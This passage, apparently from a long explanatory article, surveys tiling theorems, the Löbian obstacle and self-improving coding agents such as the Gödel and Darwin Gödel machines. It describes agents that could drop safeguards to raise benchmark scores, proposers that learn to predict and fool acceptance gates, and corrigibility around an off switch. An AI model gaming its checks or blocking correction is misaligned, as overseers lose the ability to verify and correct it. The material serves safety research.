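- If the predictor averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw. Paying after 20 heads makes the $100 more likely in all the other cases as well, and on average the coin is fair.

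So UDT uses new information unless it has a particular reason to ignore it. If a logical inductor treated the results of its own thinking the same way, its poor early beliefs would do less harm. Nobody has yet shown how to make it do so. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking longer. Demski and Martín Soto worked on a version of UDT for logical inductors, but their work didn't produce a tiling theorem.

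*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned text apparently from 2026, instead lets the agent make mistakes that average out. Its author is very probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), because the text is on the website of a mathematics PhD student who signs as Ed and lists a "Cyclic ablation paper" among his projects.

The argument begins with the observation that Faith in Joint Argmax enters the proof just once. If it fails by some amount ε, the other steps pass this error along without enlarging it:

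E(m) ≤ max E(a) + ε

The agent that was 90% sure of pressing green fits this exactly. It valued rewiring at $10 and pressing green without rewiring at $9, so ε was $1.

The agent then faces the same kind of decision over and over and learns from the rewards. The text uses a model of such learners that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. These learners test hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward, and they cannot go on ignoring a hypothesis that keeps its promises. If εₜ is the error in round t, the text shows that

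(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)/T → 0 as T grows

Mistakes about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add further errors. These also average out if the agent's estimates follow the rewards it receives and its beliefs about which of two actions is better are right as often as they should be.

What remains is still a long list. Each modification changes only one response, and the world is fair. The agent also needs some guarantee against coordination traps, and the text offers three:

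- **Independent branches.** What the agent does at one observation tells it nothing about what it does at another, and one action at o is best whatever it does at ō.
- **A dominant choice.** The agent drops independence but checks that the action it takes at o is best whatever it does at ō. The guarantee then covers only policies that pass this check, and the best policy may not be among them.
- **Exploration.** The agent tries every pair of responses infinitely often, but ever more rarely.

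The button game meets neither the requirement for independent branches nor the one for a dominant choice, because the best button depends on the other press. Both options also assume that self-modification is never the action with the highest true value. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so they add only that the agent's estimates will eventually agree with it.

Exploration avoids that assumption. The agent learns what each pair of responses is worth and picks the best pair, much as UDT 1.1 would. It doesn't have to try irreversible modifications, because fairness lets it pretend to modify itself, take the action the modification would force, and see what happens. Exploration steps broke the exact argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, but here they become so rare that they don't affect the average.

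This requires the agent to try every pair of responses, including any that opens both furnace valves. It also requires each pair's average reward to stay the same over time. An agent that makes its decision only once cannot explore.

An average that goes to zero also gives little protection against permanent mistakes. An agent that misjudges a modification in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on does so in only 1% of the first 10,000 rounds, but that still gives it 100 chances to make a change it can't undo. Everitt and colleagues showed that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that if a self-modifying agent has small flaws, such as an inaccurate model of its environment or an occasional bad choice, its errors may not average out. Its performance can fall exponentially,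 and an agent that began with the right goals can gradually lose them. In a made-up example where each rewrite reduces performance by 5%, only about 8% is left after 50 rewrites.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when the successor has its own inductor. The proof relies on a single set of probabilities to judge both the modification and the alternative, but a parent that builds a separate agent would have to compare its own estimates with that agent's.

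### Four uses for tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are still far from yielding practical advice. They have four applications in mind, which differ in who does the trusting.

A tiling theorem shows which safety properties will survive as a system changes, when one AI trusts another or its own later self. All the results so far belong in this section because the parent and the successor share a utility function and prior probabilities.

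For agents in general, tiling is a test of rationality. A decision theory is in a sense inconsistent if following it leads an agent to switch to a different one. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. A causal agent takes both boxes, but before the prediction is made, it would want to become an agent that takes only the closed one. Such results could also be relevant to how powerful AI systems would coordinate with each other.

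For humans trusting an AI, the question is whether people who built AIs according to some proposal would have reason to wish they had built them differently. Demski and colleagues think this may matter more than trust between AIs, because it concerns which properties are worth preserving. In *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to the MATS research training program, Demski explains that he begins with an agent trusting itself because that case is simpler, though already difficult. Much of the theorem would need replacing for humans, because a person does not know the AI's decision rule with certainty and may not share its goal.

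The fourth case is an AI that trusts humans. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it doesn't interfere with people who want to correct it or shut it down. In terms of trust, this means the AI has no preference for changing those people's decisions. If an operator reaches for a furnace controller's off switch, a controller that trusts the operator expects no gain from blocking the switch or from talking the operator into or out of pressing it.

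## How self-improving programs check their changes in practice

Programs that rewrite their own code now exist, and several are named after the Gödel machine that Schmidhuber described in 2003. His design requires a proof that a change is an improvement, but these programs run tests instead.

### The Gödel machine's rule

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a piece of new code together with a proof that the machine should switch to it. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the surroundings and the machine's utility function. The machine may also add facts that it reads from its own memory. The search succeeds when a proof ends with a statement of this form, for some time t shortly ahead:

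the utility of switching to the new code at time t is higher than the utility of continuing with the present code

At time t the machine hands control to the new code.

Some of these proofs are easy. For example, the machine can prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes, without calculating the utility of either choice.

The rule looks shortsighted, since the machine adopts the first rewrite that passes. But the value of continuing includes any better rewrite that the present code would find later. If waiting a day would lead to a rewrite worth 80, the machine should not be able to prove that a rewrite worth 50 today is better. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, switching is always better than waiting for another rewrite. (Consistency is enough only when a finite check could refute a false claim about utility. Otherwise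 the axioms have to be sound.)

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected in 2013 that a successor can be better than the present program and still be bad. If an asteroid is about to destroy everything the machine values, almost any rewrite that deflects it counts as an improvement. Suppose leaving the code alone is worth 0, a rewrite that deflects the asteroid but then runs the furnace dangerously is worth 10, and a rewrite that deflects the asteroid and runs the furnace safely is worth 100. If the proof searcher can't find the safe rewrite in time, the machine adopts the dangerous one. That may be the right decision in an emergency, but the rule compares each successor only with the program it replaces, so it never establishes that any successor is safe.

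### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Extra tools might seem certain to help a coding agent, for example, but a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system therefore tries each change out. It rewrites the code around a language model and leaves the model itself alone, starting from a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in existing Python projects, each round works as follows:

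1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.
4. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents, it attempts another 140.

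After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models were from 2024 and early 2025. The agents' inventions included more precise editing tools and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best result.

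These gains carried over to a model the system had not used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. The scores used for selection were somewhat inflated, though. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks on which the system had compared agents, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores probably explains part of the difference.

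The archive also accepts changes that don't improve the agent. In the SWE-bench run, agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but better agents later descended from them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a single bad change made further progress harder. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but it would first have to prove the later gain.

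The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, since its own code is what it modifies. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that the better coder is not always better at self-modification. Their system scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks but its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 48%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favor A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B.

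The newer system pools the successes and failures of each whole family of agents. It then chooses which family to extend by Thompson sampling, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. For each family, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the record, and it extends the family with the highest draw. Draws vary more for a family with 9 successes in 20 tests than for one with 90 in 200, so the system sometimes extends a little-tested family. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on both benchmarks in less time. The agent it produced also beat SWE-agent, the highest-ranked system on the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite, when both used GPT-5-mini.

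They also show that a machine with access to the true value of this measure would achieve what the Gödel machine does. But the true value depends on descendants that nobody has built yet, which are the ones a parent needs to know about when deciding whether to trust its successor's successors. The actual system can only estimate the value from descendants it has already tested.

Coding scores also don't measure whether an agent has kept a safeguard, so an agent that drops one and finishes more tasks in the time allowed will score higher. Zhang and colleagues warn that misalignment could grow over generations if tests leave out properties such as safety. They found no harmful behavior in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits.

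### What an automatic gate can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept exactly the changes that are real improvements if agents may run for an unlimited time. A gate is any program that reads the present agent p and a proposed agent q, always halts, and outputs "accept" or "reject". In the simplest version, an agent's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only agents with a higher true score than p, and complete if it accepts all such agents.

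No gate is both. Let p be an agent that outputs 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on p and q itself, then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate is not complete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

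A second theorem covers an easier task, in which a searcher reads the code of a program that lists proposals and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. The searcher fails when the first proposal is a program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and all the other proposals are copies of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it gets a program no better than p. If it doesn't, the first proposal is an improvement, but the searcher has returned either a copy of p or nothing.

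Making the gate random doesn't exempt it from the theorems. If a randomized gate always halts and errs with probability at most one third, a deterministic program can run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and return the majority answer. That program would be a gate of the kind already ruled out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct a case the gate gets wrong, but such a case still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate by watching what it accepts. The theorems don't apply to a human reviewer, who is not a program that always halts.

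A gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs is incomplete. If its axioms are sound, every change it accepts is an improvement, but it rejects infinitely many other improvements. Proving that q is better than p requires proving that p never outputs 1, and a claim of this kind may have no proof even if it is true. Moser and colleagues see this as a precise account of why the Gödel machine is conservative.

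Designers can restore the guarantees by setting limits. Suppose each agent has T steps to answer, and the searcher considers at most B proposals, each of which the proposer must produce within a fixed time. The searcher can then run everything and return the first proposal that scores higher. It returns only improvements, and it finds one whenever the B proposals contain one and all arrive in time. The earlier trick fails because a program that runs this searcher inside itself takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

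However, this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score and lower the true one. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Update | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
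| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate misses the loss because its time limit cuts off the slow answers. No program in the series refers to the gate or tries to fool it. Losing a correct but slow answer may not matter in some uses, since a late answer from a furnace controller, for example, may be worthless. The example doesn't show how often real agents would drift like this, but it supports the advice to repeat the tests from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

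### When tested improvements add up

Agents often change their code in response to tasks they failed, and the change may spoil tasks they used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when the result is still an improvement. A harness is the set of prompts, code and tools around a language model that itself stays fixed. Let Z be the share of tasks that the present agent fails, L the amount by which changes on failed tasks raise its overall average score, and D the average size of the changes, up or down, on tasks it used to solve. Then

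overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D

For example, if the agent fails 40% of tasks, with L = 0.10 and D = 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

The system has to estimate these numbers from a sample of tasks. It accepts a change only if the estimated gain minus margins for error, Δ, is positive. The true gain is at least Δ except with a small probability, which the designers can bound for each update. If the bounds for all updates add up to at most 1%, then with probability at least 99% the total gain is at least the sum of the Δs of all accepted updates, even though each agent helps write the next change. But the system needs fresh test data after each accepted update, and the test tasks have to represent what users ask for. If users' requests shift over time, the guaranteed gain shrinks accordingly.

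The sum cannot be used to predict whether more good updates will follow. Cai and colleagues show this with four equally common tasks. The first agent solves only the fourth task, for a score of 25%. Its first update also solves the first task, which raises the score to 50%. In one version of the example, the next update also solves the second task, and the score reaches 75%. In the other, every later change has no effect, and the score stays at 50%. The language model, the first agent, its tests and its first update are the same in both versions, so no measurement at the first step can distinguish them. Progress stops in the second version, but no update does harm. The tests at the later step would have to catch a harmful update.

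Like a requirement for proof, careful testing rejects many good changes. In an experiment with data-science programming tasks, agents used three methods to produce a total of 288 outputs. By rough estimates from separate tests, 26% to 39% of each method's outputs met the target for improvement, but the validation rule accepted only two of the 288. Fresh runs later gave evidence that one rejected change improved performance on the separate test tasks by at least 5.5 percentage points. The original tests had also shown an improvement, but they included too few tasks to confirm it.

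### Changes that carry proofs

Amin argues that researchers should try proofs again. Since the 1980s, researchers have built programming languages in which a program can change its own interpreter, but such programs were very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed that, in one setting, a programmer could not safely replace code with equivalent code unless the two differed only in variable names. Eurisko, a program whose rules of thumb produced new rules of thumb, was also hard to control. The field turned to safer, more limited tools. In Amin's view, self-modification was unreasonable only because nobody could check it. Proof checkers are becoming practical at scale, and language models can propose a change together with its proof.

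Amin's gate requires a proof that existing programs behave as before. If the second version preserves the behavior of the first, and the third preserves that of the second, then the third also preserves that of the first, so the guarantee holds however many changes later pass the gate. A good test score on one version gives no such assurance about the next.

This works because "existing programs behave as before" is an exact requirement. Nobody has a definition that a proof checker could use for a requirement such as "pursues the designers' goals". Requiring existing programs to behave as before is also restrictive, because the gate would block corrections to a program that gives wrong answers. Amin allows for other requirements and for weaker evidence, such as a type check or a record of a trial run, and asks which kinds of systems and gates cannot work together.

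### Does the Löbian obstacle matter for real systems?

None of these programs runs into the Löbian obstacle. Those that use tests never try to prove that a successor reasons correctly, and Amin's gate checks a proof about each change as it arrives. Researchers disagreed about the obstacle's relevance long before such systems existed.

In an online exchange, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher with experience in program verification, argued that an agent can choose changes that are easy to verify. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, record which groups could lead to which, and check the new program against this simplified model. Such methods have worked well on complex software. An agent could also require a proof with every change and accept that it will miss some safe changes. Steinhardt found the argument for studying Löb's theorem too abstract, and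 the concrete examples he knew all counted against it. People also seem to reason about themselves and each other without meeting the obstacle.

Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment in which a computer simulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the simulation would end up broken or with very different values, unless it saw how much confidence each change required and stopped early. If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's values, about a thousand will corrupt them. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per change has to be about one in a hundred billion. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach such confidence except formal proof.

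Tests of the kind that Cai and colleagues study can't fill this gap. A score can't rise above 100%, so if every accepted update must gain at least one percentage point, an agent that starts at 50% can accept at most 50 updates. A billion real improvements would have to average less than a billionth of the scale each, which is far too small to measure. Proofs can verify many small changes, but the obstacle from Löb's theorem often doesn't arise in them. For example, to replace one sorting routine with a faster one, an agent only has to prove that both give the same results.

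Fallenstein's argument is therefore strongest for successors that reason in new ways. Fallenstein noted that MIRI's researchers had begun by requiring a proof with each change, and that their worry was how to justify trust in a long line of successors, not that some safe changes lack proofs. The designers of the first agent can't inspect the millionth, so they have to argue that it will be safe because each agent before it builds only safe agents. The first agent will need the same argument for its own successors. Checking that a loop ends doesn't involve this kind of reasoning. Fallenstein admitted to having only simplified models that run into the obstacle, and no real-world AI, because nobody could yet write down such an AI.

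Another suggestion is to keep one level of the system fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this in part, because its agents cannot modify the process that maintains the archive and selects parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. But practice is also moving toward systems that can change more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Like a permanent proof checker, a fixed level can never improve, and agents that see its decisions can learn to predict them.

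Bill Hibbard pointed out that proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities. The Gödel machine's axioms, for example, state that the environment follows some probability distribution from a given set. The machine might then prove that a certain signal will arrive within 15,597 steps with probability above 99.8%. If the environment's real distribution isn't in the set, the proof is still valid but its conclusion may be false. So a billion proofs that share one doubtful assumption about the world don't bring the total risk near zero, though they do remove the risk of reasoning errors, which would otherwise add up from one change to the next.

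Demski left the proof-based approach for one in which a parent needs only reliable expectations about its successor. The programs in this section are closer to this approach, since they also act on estimates. But his theorems assume that the parent already expects its later choices to be good, and a benchmark score is little evidence that agents that don't exist yet will choose well.
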